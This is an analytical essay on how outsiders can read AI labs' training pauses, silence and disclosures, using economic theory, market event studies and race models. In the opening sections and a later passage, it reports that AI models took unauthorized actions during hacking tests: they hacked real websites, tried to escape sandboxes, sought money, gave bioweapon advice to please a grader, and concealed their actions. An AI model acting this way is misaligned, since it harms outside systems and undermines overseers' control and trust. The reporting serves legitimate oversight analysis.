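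Anthropic blamed poor security and two faults in its models. One was motivated reasoning, because the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to solve a test. Anthropic was still investigating how much the models had understood.

Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused the higher-risk training environments while it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company said it paused some training environments so it could deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

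Anthropic had some evidence that flawed training environments could cause this kind of behaviour. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. To satisfy an automated grader, it would also give advice on building bioweapons. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the hacking simulations. This makes the pause look like a sensible fix, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself and doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents.

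Outsiders still knew only part of what Anthropic knew. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company's reply of 24 August had left several questions open. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs but had not fully explained what period they covered, whether the three incidents were the only ones, or how one of its models had tried to obtain money.

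### The overlap with the mid-August reports

Anthropic did not say when the pause in its higher-risk environments began. The pause was a response to incidents that the company started looking for after 21 July, so it probably began after that date. By 31 August it had lasted several weeks and had ended for most of the training. If "several" means at least three, the pause began by 10 August.

Some of the environments were still off on 31 August. Unless Anthropic had switched those off later than the others, they were also off on 14 August, when it published its risk report, and on 18 August, when Axios contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI. Most of the paused training may also have been off on those dates, depending on when the pause began. A three-week pause that began on 30 July would have lasted until 20 August, but one that began on 22 July would have ended before the risk report. Anthropic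 said it had made the changes "over the past month", which makes the later start more likely.

At least part of the pause very probably overlapped with the reports that Anthropic wasn't pausing. That doesn't show that Anthropic said anything false. According to Axios, the company claimed that its most capable models did not require a pause, which it could believe while switching off some risky environments. The risk report covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets a risk report's coverage end up to 30 days before publication and doesn't require it to be complete about anything later. The company had introduced that rule on 8 July. Readers therefore could not conclude from the report that there had been no pause in August.

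Some later coverage instead overstated the pause. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused "training of unreleased models", although the company had mentioned only higher-risk environments. Anthropic's pause was probably longer than OpenAI's two-week pause, but Anthropic did not say what share of its training had stopped, so the lengths alone can't show which company slowed down more.

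Nolan also reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. The letter may have encouraged Anthropic to talk about its pauses, but it was a response to the summer's incidents, so it can't explain what the company did in February and April.

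### When silence is bad news

Economists have a theory that a company with good news will always disclose it, so outsiders should assume the worst about a company that stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the theory in 1981.

Suppose each lab's tests give it a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score is more reassuring and every score is equally likely. A lab can publish its real score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If every lab stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average score, 50, so every lab above 50 would publish to show that it was better than average. Outsiders would then realise that the labs still silent had scores between 0 and 50 and would assume 25, so labs between 25 and 50 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every lab has published except those with a score of 0, which gain nothing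 by publishing.

A lab's silence exposes bad results only if publishing is free, outsiders can trust what the lab publishes, and they draw the right conclusion from silence. They also have to know that the lab has results. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this last condition matters. If a lab might be silent because it has nothing to report, outsiders can't distinguish it from a lab that is withholding bad results.

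In the same example, suppose there is a 75% chance that a lab has finished its tests. It will publish any score above 33 and hide anything lower. A quarter of labs are then silent because they have no results, and their average score would be 50. Another quarter are silent because they scored below 33, and their average is about 17. Outsiders can't distinguish between these groups, so they assume that a silent lab's score is the average across both, which is 33. A lab with a score of 20 therefore looks better if it says nothing.

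The score below which a lab stays silent is:

cutoff = 100 × s ÷ (1 + s)

where s is the square root of the probability that the lab has no results. If that probability is only 4%, the cutoff falls to about 17. Silence becomes worse news as outsiders become more certain that the lab has something to disclose.

Dye's account fits Anthropic better than Grossman's and Milgrom's does, because outsiders didn't know whether there was a pause to announce. Before the security incidents came to light, Anthropic was like Dye's company with no results. As thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not noticed that its models were hacking real websites until OpenAI's troubles led it to look. Outsiders could not infer from its earlier silence that it was hiding something it knew, or that nothing had happened.

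The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news, but a pause can be bad news about a lab's models and good news about its caution. By late August, Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, had called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, and Nolan wrote that the two companies seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety. Anthropic may have found its own pause easier to disclose once OpenAI had received some praise for one. Anthropic said it published on 31 August to share some changes while it finished longer investigations.

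### How people interpret silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. The first player could stay silent but could not lie, and both players knew that the first had seen the number. In theory, the second player should have treated silence as a sign of a very low number.

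Players revealed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones. How often they hid a number depended on how they expected the other player to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least until they had received repeated feedback, so hiding a low number worked and unravelling stopped early.

A column on VoxEU, which publishes economists' research summaries, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". People who follow AI labs could probably use similar help, because they get little feedback. Labs rarely pause, and they may disclose a pause months later or never. The players in the experiment knew that the other person had a number to hide, whereas in August nobody outside Anthropic could be sure that it had a pause to disclose. It was therefore reasonable not to assume the worst,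 but it was a mistake to treat silence as if it showed that Anthropic had not paused.

### When silence is not a signal

Silence can also be uninformative if a company announces the rules for it in advance. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, built a model of how AI companies time their releases and what they publish in between. The company knows the real state of its technology, z, but outsiders see only occasional noisy signals:

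public signal = z + noise

The company controls how often these signals come out. It also chooses when to make a cheap, easily reversed change, which Buhai calls a patch, or a more expensive change, which he calls a pivot, such as a new base model. Close to a major decision, the company briefly stops publishing. Outsiders know the rule and can see that publication has stopped, so the silence doesn't surprise them. They keep revising their beliefs along the expected trend until new signals arrive.

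This works best if the quiet periods depend on what the public already believes. Buhai also considers a company that goes quiet when its private results fall within a range announced in advance. Outsiders can then infer from the silence that the results are in that range, so Buhai makes the range very narrow to leave them with almost nothing they can use. A lab that went quiet for weeks whenever its tests went badly would not fit the model, and its silence would be informative.

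Buhai predicts that companies will publish fewer system cards, release notes and similar documents just before a major release, then a burst of them at the release. If so, outsiders should be careful not to mistake launch preparations for an attempt to hide bad results. Buhai proposes ways to test this prediction but does not show that it is true.

Anthropic's behaviour in August doesn't fit the prediction very well. The company published its long risk report 18 days before it launched Mythos 5.1, and disclosed its pauses the day before. But its policy already required regular risk reports, and the incidents had put it under pressure to explain itself, so this case is a weak test of the prediction.

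Anthropic's reporting schedule resembles Buhai's announced quiet periods in one way. Readers who know that a risk report's coverage ends on 15 July can't infer anything about August from what it leaves out. Anthropic's policy sets deadlines for reporting on especially risky internal models, but not for announcing a pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Under such a system, outsiders could learn more from the absence of a pause.

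### What "no pause" meant after February

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. After that, outsiders could infer less from the absence of a pause, even if they knew for certain that there had been none. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new, more flexible policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Campbell and colleagues used the same image for central banks' binding promises.

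Continued development had never been a completely reliable sign that Anthropic thought the risk was acceptable. GovAI notes that a footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protections. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The lack of a pause could therefore have meant either that the model was safe enough or that the company was reluctant to admit it wasn't.

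Under the new policy, Anthropic can continue even if it thinks the risk across the industry is high, as long as it explains its reasons in a risk report. The company argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on what it writes. GovAI's researchers worried that if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a report, it would not get the same reaction as a pause, which would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. They were less concerned than some other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

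In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. By its own assessment, then, it was not using the new policy to continue despite a high risk. Outsiders knew this from the rating in the risk report and could not have inferred it from the lack of a pause.

Within about two months of the February change, Anthropic had stopped most work on new product features and frozen changes to its training environments. This was a substantial sacrifice, and no pause commitment appears to have required it. Much of it also protected the business, because a stolen model would be a disaster for Anthropic's sales as well as for safety. Still, the pauses show that some observers had become too cynical about the company. After the February change, thezvi wrote, many people expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

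### The model that Anthropic did not plan to release

The August risk report also led people to make the opposite mistake of reading too much into a decision. It described an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and stated that Anthropic had no current plans to release it. After Mythos Preview in April, it was natural to suspect that the company had built another model too dangerous to sell.

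The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor, presented this suspicion as fact. It stated that Anthropic would not release Model 2 because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. But Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of these.

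The summary seems to have combined two separate facts from the risk report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and it had no plans to release Model 2. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes the new rating to uncertainty after the recent incidents in hacking tests, and those incidents were not specific to Model 2. According to thezvi, the risk report also retroactively changed the February rating to "low", which suggests that Anthropic had become less sure of its earlier judgment as well as more worried about its newer models.

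*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes Anthropic's risk report, which describes Model 2 as "more capable than Mythos 5 in some areas, less capable in others". Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, a gap that thezvi estimated was about a month of progress.

The gap was larger on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved.

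| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers Mythos Preview's score and may make Model 2's advantage over it look bigger than it is. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It might therefore have underestimated Model 2, but that doesn't mean it found something alarming.

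Thezvi suggested three reasons for keeping the model private: it might be specialised for internal work, it might be too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might not want to help its rivals catch up. All are possible, but the evidence mostly favours the routine explanation. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company did take precautions, first trying the model in a limited internal deployment with better controls, but such heavy use would be strange if it had found the model unusually misaligned.

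Anthropic may have feared that criminals would misuse the model even though it used the model internally. But on 1 September, it launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which were better at hacking overall than any model it had released before. Strong hacking ability evidently didn't stop Anthropic from releasing a model if it could add safeguards or limit who used it.

Another internal model in the same risk report provides better evidence. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to deploy it widely either, inside or outside the company. If Anthropic holds back unremarkable models as well as impressive ones, outsiders can't infer much about a model from the decision to hold it back.

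Outsiders might learn a little more if the model appears in Anthropic's risk report. The company's policy requires it to include an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. But Anthropic can also include models voluntarily, so a model's inclusion doesn't prove that it met this threshold.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says most of the coverage led with the new misalignment rating. Its own headline came from another part of the same report, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had left those filters off for eleven months, so nobody had to infer this from a safety decision.

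## Market reactions to model releases and delays

Nobody appears to have published a careful study of how markets react to AI safety decisions. Market prices might help outsiders interpret those decisions, because investors lose money when they misread an announcement. The closest research is on government bonds around the release of new models. For the decision on Mythos Preview there are only press reports about share prices, and for Astra there are hardly any.

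### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how US government bond yields change around major model releases. A bond's yield is the annual return for someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the government repays it, so yields fall when prices rise.

Andrews and Farboodi first studied 15 releases by five labs in 2023 and 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average and were still lower 15 trading days after a release. (The article also says bond prices fell, but lower yields mean higher prices.) The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The average fall still exceeds 10 basis points for some bonds and lasts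 about six weeks.

Yields move every day for many reasons, so a fall around only 30 release dates could be due to chance. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and measured how yields changed around them. This test assumes that release dates within a year are random, but labs may rush to respond to each other's launches. They therefore ran a second test that kept the real dates and shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

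They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The table shows the probability of a change in yields at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of different bonds tested.

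| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted data, 15 days either side | Shifted data, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 1% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and for releases that made people expect faster progress, but weak for the longer window. The result does not depend on any single release, which matters because GPT-4 and the first public Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. But it loses statistical significance when some combinations of two or three releases are excluded.

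The evidence from share prices is less consistent. Andrews and Farboodi found no reliable change in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the labs. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared shares that are more sensitive to AI with shares that are less sensitive. The more sensitive group returned about 1.1 percentage points more in the three days around 29 releases by leading labs, and 0.3 points more around 36 releases by other developers.

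### From a lower yield to a belief

Andrews and Farboodi prefer bonds because a share price can rise for two reasons: investors expect larger profits, or they put a higher value on future money in general. A government bond pays a fixed amount, so its price mostly reflects the value of future money. For a bond that makes a single payment:

yield = (payment ÷ price)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

If a bond that pays $100 in ten years rises from $64 to $65, its yield falls from about 4.6% to 4.4%. Investors have become willing to pay more today for the same $100.

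In standard theory, hopes of rapid growth should raise bond yields, because people who expect to be rich value an extra dollar in the future less and so demand fewer bonds. Yields should also rise if investors fear human extinction or hope for such abundance that money no longer matters, because savings would be useless in either case. Greater uncertainty about the future should lower yields, because people save more to be safe. A fall in yields could therefore mean that investors expect less growth, think extinction or such abundance is less likely, or feel less certain about the future.

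Andrews and Farboodi use a simplified model to separate uncertainty from the other two. Uncertainty about growth compounds over time, so it should lower interest rates more the further ahead one looks. They found almost no such pattern. Instead, inflation-adjusted rates for periods starting ten years ahead all fell by roughly the same amount, 0.098 percentage points. In the model:

change in rates ≈ 2 × change in expected growth + change in the annual chance of an extreme outcome

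The calculation assumes a value of 2 for how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If changes in expected growth explain the whole market reaction, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If changes in the risk of extreme outcomes explain it all, the average release lowered their annual probability by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes can't explain the whole reaction, because ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both become worthless after one. A change in the probability of such an outcome therefore shouldn't affect the bonds' relative price, but that price did change at longer maturities.

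These numbers are hard to take literally. Over 30 releases, the growth explanation adds up to a cut of about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is most of the growth a rich country normally expects. Andrews and Farboodi also find the size surprising, and they discuss several explanations in which investors are optimistic about AI:

- AI may enrich people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to be worse off.
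- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save much of them and buy safe assets.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

The price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, which is some evidence against the last of these explanations. The data can't separate the others. None of the explanations easily accounts for why yields fell after good news about AI progress but didn't rise after bad news. The bad news may not really have been bad, because the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly on average even around the releases that pushed back the main Metaculus forecast. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports a further puzzling result, that yields fell around releases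 of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones.

The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concluded that, under a simple model, investors had lowered their growth expectations, their estimate of existential risk, or both. The July 2026 version concludes only that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, a weaker claim that the evidence supports much better.

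### How a release differs from a rate decision

Model releases, unlike Fed meetings, do not follow a set schedule, and no futures prices show what investors expect from them. Andrews and Farboodi use windows of six or twelve weeks, rather than the 30-minute window used for Fed announcements. Many of their windows overlap because 16 of their 30 dates are in 2025. For example, Google and OpenAI released models on consecutive days in January 2025.

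In a window that long, other AI news could move both the Metaculus forecasts and bond yields. Bauer and Swanson raised essentially the same objection to the Fed studies, and the Fed result changed sign when they controlled for public news. Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic statistics, market volatility and the tone of the news, and still found a fall in yields on longer-dated bonds. That is reassuring, but none of these controls measures news about AI.

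Yields also start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi note that some outsiders see models early. METR, which evaluates AI models, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Early access may explain a little of the fall, but a few testers seem unlikely to have moved one of the most liquid markets in the world. Rumours about a launch, or unrelated news, seem at least as likely to be the cause.

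Even if the releases did cause the fall, that wouldn't show that investors can infer private test results. Once a lab releases a model, investors can read the published scores and try the model themselves, so they don't have to infer the results from the lab's decision. They would have to do so after a delay, when they can see the decision but not the model.

### Cybersecurity shares and Mythos Preview

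The best documented market reaction followed Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time, so investors reacted by trading shares in other companies, especially cybersecurity firms.

| Date in 2026 | News | Share price changes that day |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Leak reveals the model | CrowdStrike −7%, Palo Alto Networks −6% |
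| 7 April | Anthropic withholds the model and names both companies as partners | CrowdStrike +6.2%, Palo Alto Networks nearly +5% |
| 9 April | No new decision | CrowdStrike, Okta, Cloudflare and SentinelOne −4.9% to −6.5% |
| 10 April | No new decision | CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks about −7% |

Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* gives the figures for the first two dates. Those for the last two come from Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026) and the broker XTB (2026). All are changes over a whole trading day, not adjusted for movements in the wider market.

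The March fall can't be a reaction to the decision, because Anthropic hadn't announced one. The rise on 7 April was a reaction to the announcement, but probably not to what it implied about the model's tests. Anthropic had just announced that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks would get a powerful tool that most of their competitors wouldn't. It had also published many of the test results itself.

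The falls on 9 and 10 April look more like worry about the model, but they came two and three days later, and other news may also have contributed. An early Reuters report, *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026), tied the fall on 9 April directly to Anthropic's decision. The later report also mentioned a fragile ceasefire between the US and Iran, worries about private lending to technology companies, and a broker's downgrade of Zscaler, which fell 8.8%. *Software stocks selloff* (2026) added a new model from Meta, new Anthropic tools for building AI agents, and critical comments by the investor Michael Burry. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* said the drop might surprise some people because so many leading companies were taking part in Project Glasswing. But CrowdStrike, which had access to Mythos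 Preview, fell about as much as Okta and Cloudflare, which were not launch partners, so investors seem to have been worried about the whole industry.

Much of the decline also came before the decision. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) tracked 13 cybersecurity companies from 2 January. The group was already down 19.8% at the end of March, and its April low was 25.6% below the starting point, a further fall of about 7%. By 2 November it was up 64.4%, while the S&P 500 had gained 10%. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks accounted for most of the gain. Privette thinks investors wrongly assumed in April that AI would replace security companies, when finding flaws is only part of the work. However, Privette also says the timing doesn't prove what caused the movements.

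The recovery shows why these shares are a poor measure of how alarming investors thought the tests were. A model that is very good at hacking can hurt security companies by replacing their products, or help them by frightening customers into buying more. Kumaresan's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank Stephens were already arguing at the time of the March leak that such models might increase cyber threats instead of reducing the need for security. By June this more favourable view was common. Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026) reported that Mythos had increased demand for security software, although CrowdStrike's shares fell 7% that day because its forecasts disappointed investors.

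### The August announcements about Astra

The two Astra announcements would be easier to study. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) appeared at 1:36 pm New York time on 7 August, and Forlini reported the training pause at 2:33 pm on 18 August. US markets were open both times, so economists could look for a reaction within minutes, though they would first need to know exactly when the news became public. Nobody seems to have published a measured reaction to either announcement.

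On the day of the 18 August announcement, Fortune reported that OpenAI's data centre deal with Nvidia was $145 billion smaller than previously reported. That news could have moved many of the same shares, so a daily price change would combine the effects of both.

Cybersecurity shares also move a lot without any safety decision. On 15 September, CrowdStrike rose 3% while the Nasdaq fell, as Moadel (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike Advances 3% as the AI Security Bid Outruns a Falling Tech*. Anyone waiting for a reaction to a lab's announcement could easily have mistaken that rise for one.

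### What an event study would need

Researchers would first need to know exactly when each piece of news reached the public, including through leaks. For Mythos Preview, that means starting in March. Some companies knew more than the public by then. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that the launch partners, who were already using the model, nearly doubled their disclosures of software flaws that month. For OpenAI's training pause, researchers would start from when the company disclosed it, not when the pause began.

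They would also need to know what outsiders expected. A forecasting site could keep a question open on whether each lab will delay its next model by more than a month on safety grounds. If the forecast probability was 70% just before a delay, the surprise is only 0.3, and if it was 5%, the surprise is 0.95. Researchers could then estimate:

price change = constant + slope × surprise + effects of other news

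To allow for other news, outsiders could use short windows around an announcement, compare them with the same time of day on days without one, and compare companies that the decision should affect differently. Mosk made a similar comparison for software flaws, between companies that had Mythos Preview and Chinese and Russian companies that could not get it. The choice of comparison group matters. In a small study of an AI event in February 2026, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that trading in the supposedly unaffected companies rose almost as much as in the most exposed ones.

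Researchers should also say in advance which way they expect each price to move. Otherwise they could interpret either a rise or a fall in CrowdStrike's shares as a sign of alarm.

A market reaction would still show only that investors had changed their minds about something. To find out whether they had learned about the tests, researchers would have to wait for the lab to publish its results, much as Romer and Romer waited for the Greenbook, and estimate:

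actual results − what outsiders had guessed = constant + slope × price change

If that slope is zero, investors learned nothing about the tests, even if prices moved a lot. The calculation is possible for Mythos Preview and Astra, but perhaps not for models that labs never release. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after the model concealed its actions and acted without permission in internal tests, according to *Sicherheitsalarm bei OpenAI* (2026).

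The small number of decisions is the hardest problem. Suppose a typical cybersecurity share moves 3% on an ordinary day and a safety decision moves it by an extra 1%. To detect that reliably, the effect should be at least twice its standard error, which is 3% divided by the square root of the number of decisions. That takes 36 decisions, far more than labs have announced. If the share typically moves only 0.5% in half an hour, the same calculation suggests that a single decision could be enough. It would take many more decisions to learn whether investors were reacting to the hidden test results, the lab's decision rule or its commercial motives.

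## How rivals, governments and forecasters should update

Labs have announced too few safety decisions for anyone to measure how often alarming tests lead to a pause. Rivals, governments and forecasters still have to decide what to believe when a lab pauses. They can write down rough guesses, work out what those guesses imply, and see which ones affect their conclusions most.

### A worked example

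Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a lab's private results are alarming. They expect the lab to pause 60% of the time if the results are alarming and 5% of the time if they aren't. In 1,000 such cases, the lab would pause 60 times after alarming results and 45 times after other results. A pause should therefore raise the outsiders' estimate from 10% to 60 out of 105, or 57%.

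A public incident, such as a break-in by one of the lab's models, makes a pause more likely whatever the tests showed. If outsiders then expect a pause 70% of the time with alarming results and 30% of the time without them, a pause raises their estimate of the chance that the results were alarming from about 10% to only 21%.

Outsiders can also learn a little when they hear of no pause, but how much depends on how reliably the lab announces its pauses.

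| What outsiders see | Probability if results are alarming | Probability if they are not | Updated chance of alarming results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause with no public incident | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| A pause after a public incident | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| No pause, from a lab that announces every pause | 40% | 95% | 4.5% |
| No announced pause, from a lab that announces half | 70% | 97.5% | 7.4% |

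Outsiders should give the most thought to the 5% figure, the chance that a lab pauses for ordinary reasons. If it is really 10%, the estimate after a pause with no incident falls from 57% to 40%. The 60% figure, the chance that a lab alarmed by its test results pauses, matters less. Raising it to 90% lifts the estimate only to 67%.

If a lab announces only half its pauses but chooses which ones without regard to its test results, each announced pause is as strong a piece of evidence as it would be if the lab announced them all. If the lab instead announces 80% of the pauses that follow harmless results and 30% of those that follow alarming ones, an announced pause raises the estimated probability of alarming results only to 33%.

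The numbers also depend on what the lab paused. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the main reasons were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and to improve its alignment. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The 57% doesn't apply to the new model, because a model that the company hasn't started training has no test results. The delay could still reflect what Anthropic had found in its existing models, but Amodei had been publicly calling for a slower pace since September, so the delay wasn't much of a surprise.

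### What rivals learn from a pause

A rival lab can learn from a pause that something is possible. Suppose an approach would cost $2 billion to try and would be worth $5 billion if it worked. A lab should try it only if it puts the chance of success above 40%. If its estimate is 25%, and a competitor then pauses because the same approach produced a dangerously capable model, the lab may raise its estimate to 60% and begin. Alaga and Schuett want labs that pause to stop publishing related research too, so that others can't quickly build similar models. That helps less if rivals have already learned what to look for from the pause announcement.

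A rival may also learn how far ahead the pausing lab is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper from 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of why this matters. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins:

score = skill − safety

Safety runs from 0 to 1 and is also the probability that the winner's AI doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it is just as happy for a rival to win safely, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If there are two teams and both know each other's skill, the leader chooses:

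safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would prefer to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of only 0.1 and the same enmity, the risk is 80%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have skills anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose a safety level of one-half. If both skills are public, the winner's safety level averages only one-third, because the teams often discover that they are close in skill.

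Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied a similar race and found that teams become more careful if they discover that they are far apart, and less careful if they are close. These races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins.

A pause can therefore speed up a race or slow it down, depending on what rivals believed before. A lab has less to gain by cutting corners if it thought it was level with a competitor and learns from the pause that it is far behind, but more to gain if it thought it was too far behind to compete and the pause gives it time to catch up. The danger is probably greatest when the leaders are close. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which is why Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial.

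Rivals can easily overestimate the time they have gained. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) put the six-week delay into a model of AI progress and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a product launch can slip by weeks while the research behind it hardly slows. A competitor that assumed Anthropic had lost six weeks of progress might take risks to exploit an opening much smaller than it thought.

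These race models also assume one race with one winner, whereas real companies release several AI models a year and share the market. They are more useful for seeing which beliefs matter than for predicting how a particular lab will respond.

### When labs copy one another

Suppose three labs test similar models for the same danger, which has a 50% chance of being real, and each lab's tests independently give the right answer 70% of the time. If all three pause because of their own tests, the chance that the danger is real is 93%. If the second and third pause only because the first did, the chance is still 70%. An outsider who assumes that each lab acted on its own results will be much too confident if two of them were following the first.

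Economists call this an information cascade. It can also lead labs to release models they should have held back. If the first lab's tests miss a danger and it releases its model, the other two may take that as reassurance, give too little weight to their own worrying results, and release theirs too.

Copying other labs' precautions can improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that every leading AI company should act as if the break-in at Hugging Face had happened to it, because similar, milder incidents had occurred across the industry. This is reasonable for labs that train their models in similar ways. But a lab that follows this advice will take precautions whatever its own tests show, so outsiders will learn little about its models from them.

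A lab's precautions may also spread because they help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. If a precaution spreads this way, its adoption by a fourth or fifth lab is evidence about the job market rather than about that lab's test results.

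Labs can avoid the problem if they respond to a competitor's pause by checking their own records. Anthropic did this in July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents it had missed. This gave outsiders new evidence from a second company, which they would not have had if Anthropic had only announced its own pause.

### Why governments should ask for the results

Governments have less need to guess, because they can ask to see the tests, which show directly whether the results were alarming and what kind of danger they point to, if any. In the worked example, even a pause with no public incident behind it leaves a 43% chance that the results were not alarming. A pause also doesn't show whether any danger lies in hacking, biology or the model's own behaviour, and a government would respond differently to each.

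If officials ask every large lab for the same test results on the same schedule, they also avoid punishing caution, because pausing brings no extra scrutiny. Investigating only the labs that pause would give a lab with worrying results a reason to carry on quietly.

Officials need to know how a lab produced its test results. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may, intentionally or not, run their tests in ways that keep their models below the danger threshold. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, so they could also see an unannounced pause. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

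### What the disclosure rules require

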